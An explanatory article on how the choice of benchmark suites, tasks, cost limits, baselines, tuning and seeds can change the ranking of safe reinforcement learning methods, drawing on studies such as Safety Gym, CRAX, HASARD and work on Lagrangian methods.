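# Missing baselines, seeds and benchmarks in comparisons of AI safety methods

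## What a comparison of safety methods contains

A safety method is a technique for making an AI system do less harm while it learns or works. Researchers who propose a new method usually support it by comparing it with older ones on the same tests and reporting which did better. The result depends on the methods themselves and on what the researchers include in the comparison or leave out. Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) has the most developed tests of this kind. In safe RL, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping a separate measure of harm within a limit.

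In one simulated task, a small wheeled robot earns reward for driving to a goal and must stay out of hazard zones marked as circles on the floor. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way of penalising the robot for unsafe behaviour and compares it with two older ways on this task. The robot exceeded the permitted amount of harm in 65% of training episodes (attempts from start to reset) under the oldest method, 62% under the other old method and 35% under the new one. The new method appears clearly better. To judge whether it is, a reader needs to know what the robot's problem is, how the three methods address it, and what else the team had to decide before it could report those percentages.

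### The constrained problem

Researchers usually write the robot's problem as a constrained Markov decision process. The ordinary, unconstrained kind has states (where the robot is, where the hazards are), actions (what the wheels do), a rule giving the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone, and a reward rₜ at each time step t. The constrained kind adds a second number, the cost cₜ, which the environment issues when the robot does something unsafe, and a cost limit d. A policy π is the robot's rule for choosing actions. The learning algorithm looks for the policy that solves

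maximise E[Σ rₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d,

where each sum runs over one episode and E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. In words: earn as much reward as possible, on average, among the policies whose average cost per episode stays at or below d. Some papers also give later steps less weight than earlier ones, which changes the sums but not the idea.

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the field's standard form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their tests, each step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1 and every other step had a cost of 0. An episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the cost limit d was 25. A policy therefore counted as safe if the robot averaged no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode.

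A method can keep its average cost within the limit and still exceed the limit in many episodes. In the wheeled-robot case, Zhang and colleagues also set the limit at 25. Their method's mean cost over the whole of training was 22, but 35% of the episodes went over the limit.

### The Lagrangian method

A designer who subtracts harm from reward and trains as usual has to choose in advance how much weight to give harm. Ray and colleagues point out that a weight set too low produces unsafe behaviour, that one set too high can stop the agent from learning anything, and that no one can check the weight before running the algorithm.

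A Lagrangian method keeps the exchange rate but lets it move. Let θ stand for the adjustable numbers in the policy (the weights of a neural network), f(θ) for the expected reward, and g(θ) for the expected cost minus d, so that g(θ) ≤ 0 means the policy keeps within the limit. The algorithm works on the expression

f(θ) − λg(θ), with λ ≥ 0,

adjusting θ to make it larger and λ to make it smaller. The weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price in reward of one unit of cost. While the policy breaks the limit, g(θ) is positive and raising λ makes the expression smaller, so λ goes up and unsafe behaviour becomes dearer. Once the policy is inside the limit g(θ) is negative, and λ drifts back towards zero. The update, as OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives it in the documentation of a widely used software library, is

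λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(C − d)),

where C is the average cost under the current policy and η is a step size. With η = 0.035 and a limit of 25, an average cost of 40 adds 0.525 to λ in one update, and an average cost of 20 takes off 0.175. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) has a homelier version: a self-driving car earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision, and the designer picks an acceptable collision rate and raises the fine until the car meets it.

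λ responds too late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks around when the cost has come down. The robot is then overcautious, λ falls, and the cost rises again. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attributed violations during training to this overshoot and oscillation. They used a method from control engineering to make λ also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. Zhang and colleagues took this further with a rule that estimates the disturbances affecting the cost and gradually tightens the target from the robot's starting cost down to the limit.

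The three methods in the wheeled-robot case all use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very common learning algorithm, and differ in how they adjust λ. PPO with the simple update above is called PPO-Lagrangian, and is the usual simple baseline in safe RL.

### Baselines, tasks, seeds and budgets

A baseline is an existing method that researchers run alongside a new one for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used two on this task, PPO-Lagrangian and the 2020 variant. Another useful baseline is plain PPO, which ignores the safety limit. Ray and colleagues ran it to show that their environments were not safe by default. A safety method deserves credit for meeting a limit only if an agent that ignores safety would break it.

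A task is one robot with one job and one set of things to avoid, such as a wheeled robot that must reach goals while avoiding hazard zones. A suite is a published collection of tasks, usually with rules for measurement and code for baselines. Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI, has three robots, three jobs and two obstacle densities, which combine into 18 constrained tasks. Safety-Gymnasium is a later suite of the same kind.

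Two training runs of the same method on the same task give different results because the network's starting weights, the robot's exploratory moves and the layout of the arena depend partly on chance. The seed is the number that fixes this randomness for one run, and "five seeds" means five independent runs. Zhang and colleagues used five seeds, and their full figures for the percentage of violating episodes are 65.2 ± 22.6 for PPO-Lagrangian and 35.0 ± 13.9 for the new method. The wide spreads make the difference much less clear-cut than "65% against 35%".

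Two budgets limit a comparison. The tuning budget is the number of settings (step sizes, starting values and so on) that the researchers try for a method before the runs they report. The computing budget is the processor time, simulated steps or money available for everything. Zhang and colleagues needed 720 training runs, before any side experiments, to test 12 combinations of robot and job with four learning algorithms, three rules for λ and five seeds. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made 2,480 runs on only eight tasks and reported that these took about 57,000 processor-core hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. A team that wants more seeds within a fixed computing budget must give up tasks, baselines or settings.

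### Where choices enter

To get a result, a team must choose a benchmark suite, tasks from the suite, a cost limit, baselines, settings for every method, a number of seeds and a measure of violation. These choices can favour the new method even if nobody cheats, because the team has typically spent months with its own method, knows where it works, and makes at least some of the choices after seeing early results.

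Developers test on tasks where there is a problem to fix, and those are also the tasks where their fix will show. Zhang and colleagues, to their credit, reported results for two robots doing the same job. With the wheeled robot, the new rule for λ lowered the share of violating episodes by 30 percentage points. With a many-legged robot, all three PPO variants violated in fewer than half a percent of episodes, so the task barely separates them. The choice of suite has the same effect on a larger scale, because a suite made up mostly of one sort of task favours methods that suit it. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran seven safe RL methods on eight tasks in a new, much faster suite and found no overall winner. One of them, FOCOPS, was at its best steering around obstacles and at its worst walking forward. A paper that tested it only on steering could report the results honestly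 and still mislead readers about how well it does on other tasks.

Changing the cost limit alone can reverse a ranking. Spoor and colleagues tested limits of 10 and 25 on a task where a robot pushes a box. At 10, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit with an average cost of 8.9, while the 2020 variant exceeded it with 10.7. At 25, PPO-Lagrangian slightly exceeded the limit with 25.4, while the variant stayed within it with 20.4. Many teams use 25 because earlier teams did, but an inherited limit can favour one method as easily as a hand-picked limit can.

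The main risk with baselines is leaving out the strongest one. A team may use a more familiar method instead because the strongest has no code for the chosen benchmark suite or is slow to run. In tests by Tomilin and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the safety limit on every task at the two harder difficulty levels, but it never earned the highest reward among the safe methods there, while P3O did so on three of the eight tasks at each level. Outperforming PPO-Lagrangian alone is therefore fairly weak evidence that a new method earns high reward.

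Good faith probably helps least with settings, because getting a new method to work at all means trying settings for it, while the baseline often runs on its library's defaults. Lagrangian methods are sensitive to their settings. According to OmniSafe, a large starting value or step size for λ can leave the agent with little reward, and a small one can let it break the limit. Settings unrelated to safety matter too. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's bound on how far a single update may shift the policy, the reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two other methods on a box-pushing task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81. This moved all three ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them.

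Zhang and colleagues tested three values of one setting in their own method on a task with a faster car, and got violation rates of 70%, 33% and 20%. Their main experiments used the middle value, not the one with the lowest rate. But they report PPO-Lagrangian and the 2020 variant at only one setting each, with violation rates of 84% and 79%, so a reader cannot tell how far a similar search would have lowered these rates.

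A method's score varies by chance from one seed to another. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, the 95% confidence interval around a final score, averaged over tasks, extended about 40% of the mean on either side with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty. Researchers also respond differently to good and bad luck, because a team has little reason to run more seeds after a pleasing result but looks for a bug after a disappointing one.

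The last component is the measure of violation. Zhang and colleagues count episodes over the limit during training, which is sensible because their rule for λ is meant to stabilize training. Another team might measure only the finished policy. Tomilin and colleagues tracked four methods through training on a task where a humanoid robot must keep below a speed limit. Three of the methods broke the cost limit during training, but all four satisfied it at the end. All four would therefore appear safe if only the finished policies were measured, but only one would if violations during training counted.

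### Why a wrong ranking matters more for safety

If a bad comparison leads someone to choose a method that is slower or scores worse than promised, they can discover the mistake by using the method. With a safety method, the mistake shows up as the harm the method was supposed to prevent. Most of this research still takes place in simulators, where that harm is only a number, and Zhang and colleagues leave real robots to future work. For now, a wrong ranking mainly leads researchers to pursue the wrong ideas. But Ray and colleagues expected training to move into the real world as simulators fell short, and collisions during learning would then be real. OpenAI also expected that developers would build measures of safety into the tests of their systems, and that governments might use those measures to set standards. A ranking error would then affect many people who had never read the paper.

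Another, more technical reason is that small errors near the safety limit have large effects. Under the rule that Ray and colleagues propose, any agent that fails the limit ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever reward it earned. PPO-Lagrangian's 25.4 on the box-pushing task exceeds the limit of 25 by 0.4, while the spread across its ten seeds was 2.4. A difference that small would hardly change a method's ranking on speed or score, but here it determines whether the method counts as safe.

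### The problem as stated in 2019

Ray and colleagues wrote of safe RL, "Different papers use different environments and evaluation procedures". This made it hard to compare methods and to see which lines of research deserved more work. Even the meaning of "safer during training" varied. Some groups compared learning curves and preferred the one with fewer or smaller spikes over the limit, while others counted every entry into an unwanted state. Ray and colleagues proposed Safety Gym, a common set of tasks with a protocol that covers the reward and cost of the final policy and the cost incurred throughout training. Its first results overturned an earlier published ranking.

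Papers that share tasks still measure success differently. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest violation on Safety-Gymnasium, with reward at or near the best. *CSPO* (2026) reports a faster return to safety, and higher reward under the constraint, than two established families of methods. Zhang and colleagues report fewer violating episodes in training. All three claims may well be right, but nobody could rank the methods from them.

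## Choosing the benchmark suite, the tasks and the cost limits

A team comparing methods first chooses a benchmark suite. The suite determines which earlier results the team can compare with its own, narrows the choice of tasks, and usually provides a default cost limit.

### What the suites contain

Safety Gym, released in 2019, includes tasks, cost signals, baseline code and a measurement protocol, and most later suites have the same parts. Ray and colleagues provided 18 constrained tasks and nine more for debugging how well an agent does the task separately from how safely it acts. The software rearranges the arena at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route.

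Safety Gym relied on connecting software that was no longer supported after 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the suite without it as *Safety-Gymnasium*. They kept the three robots, added a racing car and a four-legged "ant", and wrote new tasks for camera input and for several robots at once. They also included speed-limit tasks, where a robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs cost when it goes too fast. Researchers already used such tasks widely, but according to the project's README (mirrored on Ecosyste.ms), no official library for them existed, so people had to construct the costs from other data that the simulator returned. SafePO, the accompanying code library, has 16 algorithms, which Ji and colleagues analysed on 54 environments. OmniSafe is a separate library that works with the same tasks.

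Safe-Control-Gym, a suite from 2022, has simple machines, such as a cart balancing a pole and a small quadrotor, and lets the user disturb their controls or change their mass. A Toronto thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, presents it as a test of robustness and transfer as well as constraints, with methods from both control engineering and reinforcement learning. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) gathered tasks from earlier papers into one free code base when most suites needed a proprietary physics engine. Its four robots and four jobs make 16 tasks. The *Bullet-Safety-Gym* page on Ecosyste.ms now directs readers who want maintained code to Safety-Gymnasium and Safe-Control-Gym.

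In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) aimed for breadth, with 72 ready-made tests that include drones, robot arms and "ghosts", which are hazards that move towards the robot. They built every method on the same learning algorithm, so that differences in the results would come from the safety part, and set the cost limit to zero.

Unlike the others, HASARD runs on the engine of the video game Doom. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) objected that Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks involve no vertical movement and only require the agent to avoid collisions on the way to a target. Their agent sees a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels, and its tasks include climbing down a cave without a damaging fall and firing rockets at moving targets without hitting bystanders. Each of the six tasks has three difficulty levels and its own cost limit, which the team set by experiment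 to be demanding but leave some margin for error.

CRAX, from a later team that Tomilin also led, uses simulated robots again and is fast because it runs entirely on a graphics processor. Four of its eight tasks are based on Safety-Gymnasium. The four new ones are stepping between hazards on a path, crouching under a low ceiling, walking with some feet off the ground, and reaching with an arm. Each task has three levels.

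### Different suites, different winners

The papers behind five of these suites each name a method, or a family of methods, that did best.

| Suite | Tasks, counting levels | Constrained methods compared | Cost limit | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 18 | PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO | 25 | Lagrangian methods |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 16 | TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO, PDO | Varies by task | TRPO-Lagrangian |
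| GUARD | 72 | TRPO-Lagrangian, FAC, IPO, CPO, PCPO, two action-correcting methods | 0 | Lagrangian methods (for safety) |
| HASARD | 18 | PPOCost, PPO-Lagrangian, PPOSauté, PPOPID, P3O | Varies by task | PPOPID |
| CRAX | 24 | The five in HASARD, plus FOCOPS and CRPO | 25 | P3O and FOCOPS |

TRPO is a predecessor of PPO that explicitly bounds how far one update may change the policy, and CPO is TRPO with the cost limit built into each update. PPOPID is PPO using Stooke and colleagues' 2020 rule for adjusting λ. P3O multiplies cost by a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks otherwise.

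No constrained method appears in all five rows. The Lagrangian methods did well in the first three suites, none of which included PPOPID, P3O or FOCOPS. The HASARD experiments omit FOCOPS even though it dates from 2020, so PPOPID ranked first there among five methods.

HASARD and CRAX make the closest comparison. Their teams share a lead author, tested five of the same methods and trained for 500 million steps. On HASARD, PPOPID stayed within the cost limits and usually earned the highest reward, and Tomilin and colleagues called it "arguably the most effective method". P3O earned high rewards but exceeded the limit on several tasks. On CRAX, P3O had the best safe result more often than any other method, while PPOPID had it in one case out of 24. Differences between the benchmarks could explain the reversal. The HASARD agent works from images and chooses among a few button presses, whereas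 a CRAX robot normally receives position and distance readings and applies continuous forces. The cost limits also differ, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time to find which reversed the ranking.

Some evidence suggests that results depend on whether agents learn from camera images or position readings. Tomilin and colleagues retrained four CRAX agents, including P3O and FOCOPS, on camera images. All four got less reward, and the constrained ones no longer stayed reliably within the cost limit. On five of the eight tasks, even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful. A team that plans to use its method on a robot with cameras should probably not choose it from results based on position readings.

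### Wins and safety in CRAX

CRAX's summary shows how much a suite's conclusions depend on the way it combines its results. It counts each task at each level once, which gives 24 results. For each result, a method is safe if its average cost per episode is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Share of tasks kept safe |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 2 | 12% |
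| PPOCost (subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight) | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté (shows the agent its remaining allowance of cost) | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (bounds expected cost and the size of each update) | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO (pursues reward when within the limit, lower cost when over it) | 3 | 58% |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that P3O and FOCOPS are the strongest methods. PPO-Lagrangian is the strongest by the last column, since it broke the limit on one of 24 tasks while P3O broke it on seven. An engineer who must not exceed the limit would reasonably prefer PPO-Lagrangian despite its lower reward. Someone who can inspect each trained policy and discard the unsafe ones might prefer P3O.

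The count of wins doesn't show how large each win is. At the hardest level of one task, a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four feet off the floor. P3O won with a reward of 0.1, while the other four methods that kept within the limit scored 0.0. PPO, which does not enforce the limit, scored 15.6. None of the safe agents had learned to walk in any useful sense, but the result adds as much to P3O's total as a large win would.

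The strict cost cut-off at 25 also affects which method wins. On the easiest level of the task in which a ball-shaped robot moves to goals among hazards, FOCOPS earned the highest reward of any method, 37.2, but its average cost was 25.1. It therefore counts as unsafe, and PPO-Lagrangian wins with a reward of 34.3. Judging by the per-task figures, three of the 24 wins would go to a different method if the rule allowed costs up to 25.5. CRPO would then tie with FOCOPS at five wins each, and PPO-Lagrangian would drop to one.

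### Selecting tasks from a suite

Teams often run only part of a suite. Gronauer complained that many papers on new algorithms test "only a tailored set of environments", which makes it hard to judge what they contribute.

Suppose a new method and an old one are equally good on average over 18 tasks. On any one task, either may be ahead. Let Dᵢ be the new method's score minus the old one's on task i, and suppose that these differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the author sorts the 18 differences and keeps the six largest, their expected values are

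1.82σ, 1.35σ, 1.07σ, 0.85σ, 0.66σ and 0.50σ.

The six differences sum to 6.25σ, an average of 1.04σ. The paper would show the new method ahead on all six tasks, by about one standard deviation on average, when there is no overall difference. A reader who applied an ordinary t-test to six differences of these sizes would get t ≈ 5.3 and a p-value of about 0.003, because the test doesn't account for the 12 missing tasks. Dropping only the six worst tasks and reporting the other 12 would produce a smaller average lead of 0.52σ. Six tasks drawn at random would on average show no difference.

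An author can end up reporting the best six tasks without meaning to deceive. When the new method does badly on a task, it looks as if something is wrong with the setup, and a team short of time may set that task aside to fix later.

Choosing tasks by type can also affect which method looks better, even if the choice is made before anyone has seen a result. Three CRAX tasks involve steering to a goal, pushing a block or reaching with an arm. FOCOPS earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian at all three levels of each task, though it slightly exceeded the limit in two of the nine results. Four other tasks involve walking or running forward. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward in 11 of their 12 results, and both methods scored zero in the other.

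The choice of difficulty level can also change which method wins. With the ball-shaped robot among hazards, PPO-Lagrangian wins at the first level, FOCOPS at the second and P3O at the third.

GUARD's conclusion that Lagrangian methods are safest also depends on the choice of tests, because it comes from four of the 72. In their overview, Zhao and colleagues write that action-correcting methods, which adjust each action before the robot takes it, can cut cost further than CPO or the Lagrangian methods. The order is reversed when they average the results by family on four tests, chosen to span simple and complex robots and easy and hard hazards. Lagrangian methods are then safest and action-correcting ones least safe. They explain that correction works on simple robots but fails on complex ones such as the ant, where the cost of an action is harder to predict. Their averages over all robots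 give this ranking some support, because one of the two action-correcting methods failed to learn safe behaviour on most jobs.

### Limits that bind

After choosing the tasks, the team needs to set a cost limit for each. The limit should be low enough that an agent that ignores safety would exceed it.

Researchers can check whether a cost limit binds by running the same learning algorithm without any constraint and seeing whether it exceeds the limit. In Gronauer's results, unconstrained TRPO incurred between 2.5 and 39 times the permitted cost, so all 16 limits bind. At the easiest level of CRAX, the limit does not bind in two tasks. In one, a two-legged robot walks along a path with hazardous patches, and in the other, a humanoid has to stay below a height limit. Unconstrained PPO averaged costs of 15.0 and 20.2 on them, against a limit of 25. None of the four constrained methods that Tomilin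 and colleagues followed through training on these tasks exceeded the limit at any point. The limit on the path task does not bind at the second level either, where PPO's cost was 21.8.

Both of PPO's wins in the summary table come from these tasks, which also raise every method's share of tasks kept safe. Without the three non-binding results, PPO's share falls from 12% to zero, P3O's from 71% to 67% and PPO-Lagrangian's from 96% to 95%. The correction is small because CRAX has 21 other results. In a paper with six tasks, two non-binding limits would make up a third of the evidence on safety, and readers could not tell that the limits were non-binding without an unconstrained baseline.

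A task with a non-binding cost limit can still show that a method is too cautious. On the easiest path task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 877, compared with 8,262 for PPO. The limit did not require any loss of reward, so the gap must come from FOCOPS or its settings.

Whether a limit binds depends partly on the learning algorithm. Tomilin and colleagues also tried SAC, which reuses old experience that PPO would discard. Unconstrained SAC exceeded the limit on the low-ceiling task, where PPO had stayed within it. A team whose method builds on SAC therefore needs to check the limit against unconstrained SAC. Suite designers can reduce the problem by basing the rule on an unconstrained agent's behavior. CRAX's speed-limit task does this, with thresholds at 100%, 75% and 50% of the speed that such an agent reaches.

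Limits can also be too strict to tell methods apart. With the six-legged robot, for example, every safe agent stood more or less still. GUARD sets its limit at zero, but Zhao and colleagues found that CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods had trouble reaching zero cost even when that was their target. If all methods miss the limit, they have to be compared by how much cost each incurred.

Between these extremes, equal changes to the cost limit can have unequal effects on reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. A limit of 25 can be severe on one task and lenient on another, so researchers have to measure its effect on each task.

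### The Lagrange multiplier on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues made that measurement for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, a simple robot circles inside a boundary, drives to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, a hopper, a two-legged walker, a "half-cheetah" or an ant runs forward under a speed limit.

They first switched off the automatic adjustment of λ, the weight that a Lagrangian method puts on cost. For each task they trained PPO with 25 fixed weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, with ten seeds per weight. This took 2,000 of their 2,480 runs. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and they averaged reward and cost over the last 5% of training. They also rescaled the updates so that a weight of 1 gave reward and cost equal influence on every task.

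Plotting reward against cost for the 25 weights gives an estimate of the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that no other policy beats on both counts. Its slope is the extra reward that one more unit of permitted cost would bring. Tightening the cost limit a little loses hardly any reward where the curve is flat but a lot where it is steep, so a limit on the steep part is restrictive.

The shape of the curve differs between tasks. On the circling task it is steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond, so a limit of 50 would be only slightly looser in effect than one of 25. On the button task it is nearly straight. For the hopper it is steep below 25, flatter between 25 and 300, and steep again above 300. The weight that just meets a given limit also varies greatly between tasks, with a wide spread across seeds, so a weight tuned on one task is a poor guide to the next.

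The team then compared three ways of choosing λ: the best fixed weight for each limit, the simple update of PPO-Lagrangian, and PPOPID. They used limits of 10 and 25 on the four arena tasks, and 25 and 400 on the four speed tasks. The table gives the method with the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit, and the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend for future work.

| Task | Best at the tighter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
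|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed weight | PPOPID | 20, 150 |
| Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | None within the limit | 15, 40 |
| Button | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | 50, 150 |
| Push | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | PPO-Lagrangian | PPOPID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | 5, 400 |
| Half-cheetah | PPOPID | Fixed weight | 5, 400 |
| Ant | PPOPID | PPO-Lagrangian | 5, 400 |

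Only the walker task has the same winner at both cost limits. At the tighter limits, PPO-Lagrangian is best on five tasks and PPOPID on two. At the looser limits, PPOPID is best on four and PPO-Lagrangian on two. The safety ranking also reverses: PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the tighter limits on seven tasks and PPOPID on three, but at the looser limits PPO-Lagrangian did so on five and PPOPID on six. A paper proposing PPOPID would therefore find reasonable support for calling it the better method if it tested only at the looser limits, though results from the tighter limits alone would be strong evidence against that claim.

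Some of these reversals may be chance. PPOPID exceeded the tighter limit on the push task by 0.7, which is about the standard error of its average over ten seeds. Its failures on the hopper and the walker are similarly uncertain. Its failures on the goal and button tasks are clearer, with average costs of 27.5 and 15.6 against a limit of 10. However, the experiments used only one setting for PPOPID, with one of its three terms at zero. Spoor and colleagues describe this as the most common choice in practice, but better settings might have lowered those costs. The study therefore gives good evidence that rankings depend on the limit, but weaker evidence about which method suits which limit.

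The recommended limits are chosen from the curves so that each task has at least one in a steep region and one in a flatter region. The customary limit of 25 is not recommended for any task. The team compared the three methods at only five of the 17 recommended limits, so how they rank at the other 12 is still unknown. Following the recommendations at least doubles the number of runs, because a Lagrangian method has to be trained from scratch for each limit. The limits apply only to these versions of the tasks and to training with PPO. Preliminary runs with SAC produced curves of a different shape.

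### One standard suite or several

A standard suite makes papers comparable, which is why Ray and colleagues proposed one in 2019. A fixed list of tasks also makes omissions visible. Readers who know that a suite has 18 tasks will expect an explanation if a paper reports only six, but a team that builds its own tasks can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing. Shared code also saves teams from writing their own version of each rival method.

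The new suite CRAX takes its navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, but Tomilin and colleagues added goals and packed the hazards more densely to keep the tasks hard, and they warn that the scores are not comparable with published ones. They matched one task closely, the ant under a speed limit, and trained PPO-Lagrangian on it in both suites. Both versions finished with a reward near 3,000 and a cost around the limit of 25, but the reward levelled off after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The suites use different physics engines and PPO code, which is enough to make a method appear to learn twice as fast on nominally the same task.

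One argument against a single standard is that researchers can overfit to it. Random layouts stop an agent from memorising an arena, but they don't stop researchers from keeping, year after year, the ideas that raise scores on the same tasks. None of these suites' papers measures how much this has happened in safe RL. The disagreement between HASARD and CRAX at least shows that success on one suite does not always carry over to another.

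A standard also fixes a definition of safety, and the one used in this field is narrow. Nearly all the results above concern average cost per episode. Consider a robot that incurs no cost for 39 episodes and spends every step of the fortieth inside a hazard. At 1,000 steps per episode and a cost of 1 per step, its average is exactly 25, so it meets a limit of 25 if the rule allows costs equal to the limit. Ray and colleagues list stricter alternatives, such as a cap on the probability of a high-cost episode, a limit on the average of the worst episodes, or a separate limit for every state. CRAX tests none of these. Some HASARD tasks have hard constraints, where touching lava, for instance, ends the episode at once.

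Ray and colleagues also discuss a deeper version of this objection. The environment in a suite always gives the correct cost, but outside a simulator somebody has to specify what counts as harm. Critics argue that constrained learning only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. The reply is that people can teach an agent costs by example, as they already do with rewards, and that a rule like "do not strike a human" should carry over between jobs. Whether or not this reply holds, a suite that always gives correct costs cannot test whether a method copes with incorrect ones.

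The last objection is that papers using the same suite share its errors. When Ji and colleagues rebuilt Safety Gym, they had to adjust two of its three robots because they oscillated excessively while running. The README mirrored on Ecosyste.ms mentions further bug fixes. Experiments that used those two robots in the original suite all had the same fault, so agreement among their results could not have exposed it. How much the oscillation changed any ranking is unknown.

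On balance, a standard suite seems worth having for comparisons between papers, and the best way to guard against its weaknesses is to add a second suite of a different kind. Leading on both Safety-Gymnasium and HASARD is much stronger evidence for a method than leading on twice as many tasks from only one of them.

Even if all teams agreed on a suite, two of them could report results with no robot, difficulty level or cost limit in common. All the suites here let the user change the cost limit or the hazards. Seven of CRAX's eight robots can attempt its speed-limit task, but the main results use only the humanoid. Teams also choose how long to train. PPO-Lagrangian had 2 million steps in the ant comparison, 35 million in the study by Spoor and colleagues and 500 million in CRAX's main results.

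## Choosing baselines and tuning them fairly

Once a team has set its tasks and cost limits, it has to decide which existing methods to use as baselines and how much effort to put into tuning each one. These are separate decisions, so a team can choose the right baselines and still tune them badly.

### The baselines a comparison needs

Each baseline rules out a different explanation of the new method's success. A baseline without the safety constraint rules out the possibility that the task was safe anyway. It also shows how much the constraint reduces reward. This baseline should use the same learning algorithm as the new method.

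A fixed penalty subtracts cost from reward at a constant weight. If it does as well as the new method, the new method's added complexity is unnecessary. A fair test needs several weights, because one badly chosen weight can make fixed penalties look useless. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle with penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. At a weight of 1 the robot earned high reward but incurred very high costs, and at 5 it kept its cost low but never learned to earn any reward. When Spoor and colleagues tried 25 weights per task, the best one beat both adaptive methods in two of their 16 combinations of task and limit.

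Beating a tuned Lagrangian method rules out the explanation that any method that adjusts the weight during training would have done as well. Comparing against the strongest recent method shows whether the new method improves on current work or only on old work. This second baseline is harder to pick because HASARD and CRAX report different methods as strongest. A reasonable choice is the method that performs best on the suite most like the team's own tasks, preferably in results from someone other than its inventors. Leaving this baseline out is sometimes justified when running it would take too much compute.

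The team should also run its own method without the new part. Stooke and colleagues did this well in 2020. Their rule for λ, the weight on cost, adds two terms to the usual update. Setting both to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method, so any difference in results comes from those terms. They trained both versions with a wide range of step sizes for λ, four runs each, and plotted final reward against total excess cost during training. At larger step sizes, the ordinary method's oscillations shrank and eventually disappeared, but its reward also fell. With the added term for the size of the current violation, the agent reached combinations of high reward and low cost that the ordinary method did not reach at any step size. If Stooke and colleagues had used only one small step size, they would have credited the new term with removing oscillations that a better-tuned baseline can also remove.

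A random baseline takes almost no effort to add, and *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, December 2025) recommends including one in most comparisons. The guidelines come from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study how to select and configure algorithms automatically. For a robot, a useful equivalent is to stand still, which earns almost no reward and usually causes few safety violations. A safe agent that earns no more reward than a motionless one has not learned the task.

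### Constrained Policy Optimization from 2017 to 2020

The history of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) shows that a comparison can include nearly all of these baselines and still produce a ranking that does not last.

CPO calculates a new weight at every update, whereas a Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next. CPO estimates how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward among those that keep predicted cost within the limit and stay within a set distance of the old policy. If no such change exists, it takes a step chosen only to lower cost.

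Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can overshoot the cost limit d:

new cost ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

δ is the permitted distance between the old and new policies, and γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count for less than the one before. ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action in place of the old policy. In the CPO experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which makes the permitted overshoot about 5,600ε. Even with ε as small as 0.01, the bound would allow a cost 56 above the limit, and the limits in those experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10. The guarantee was too loose to show how safe CPO would be in practice, so the evidence for it had to come from experiments.

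"Constrained Policy Optimization" (CPO) tested five combinations of robot and task, with five or ten seeds each. In one task the robot earns reward for running round a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower strip, and in the other it collects apples and avoids bombs. The baselines were TRPO without any constraint, fixed penalties, and a Lagrangian method with the same TRPO-style updates as CPO. The paper also tested CPO without its failure predictor, a small network that estimates the chance of entering an unsafe state soon and adds it to the cost. The only baseline missing was a recent rival method. The paper argued that several earlier methods were unsuitable because of their assumptions or the computation they needed.

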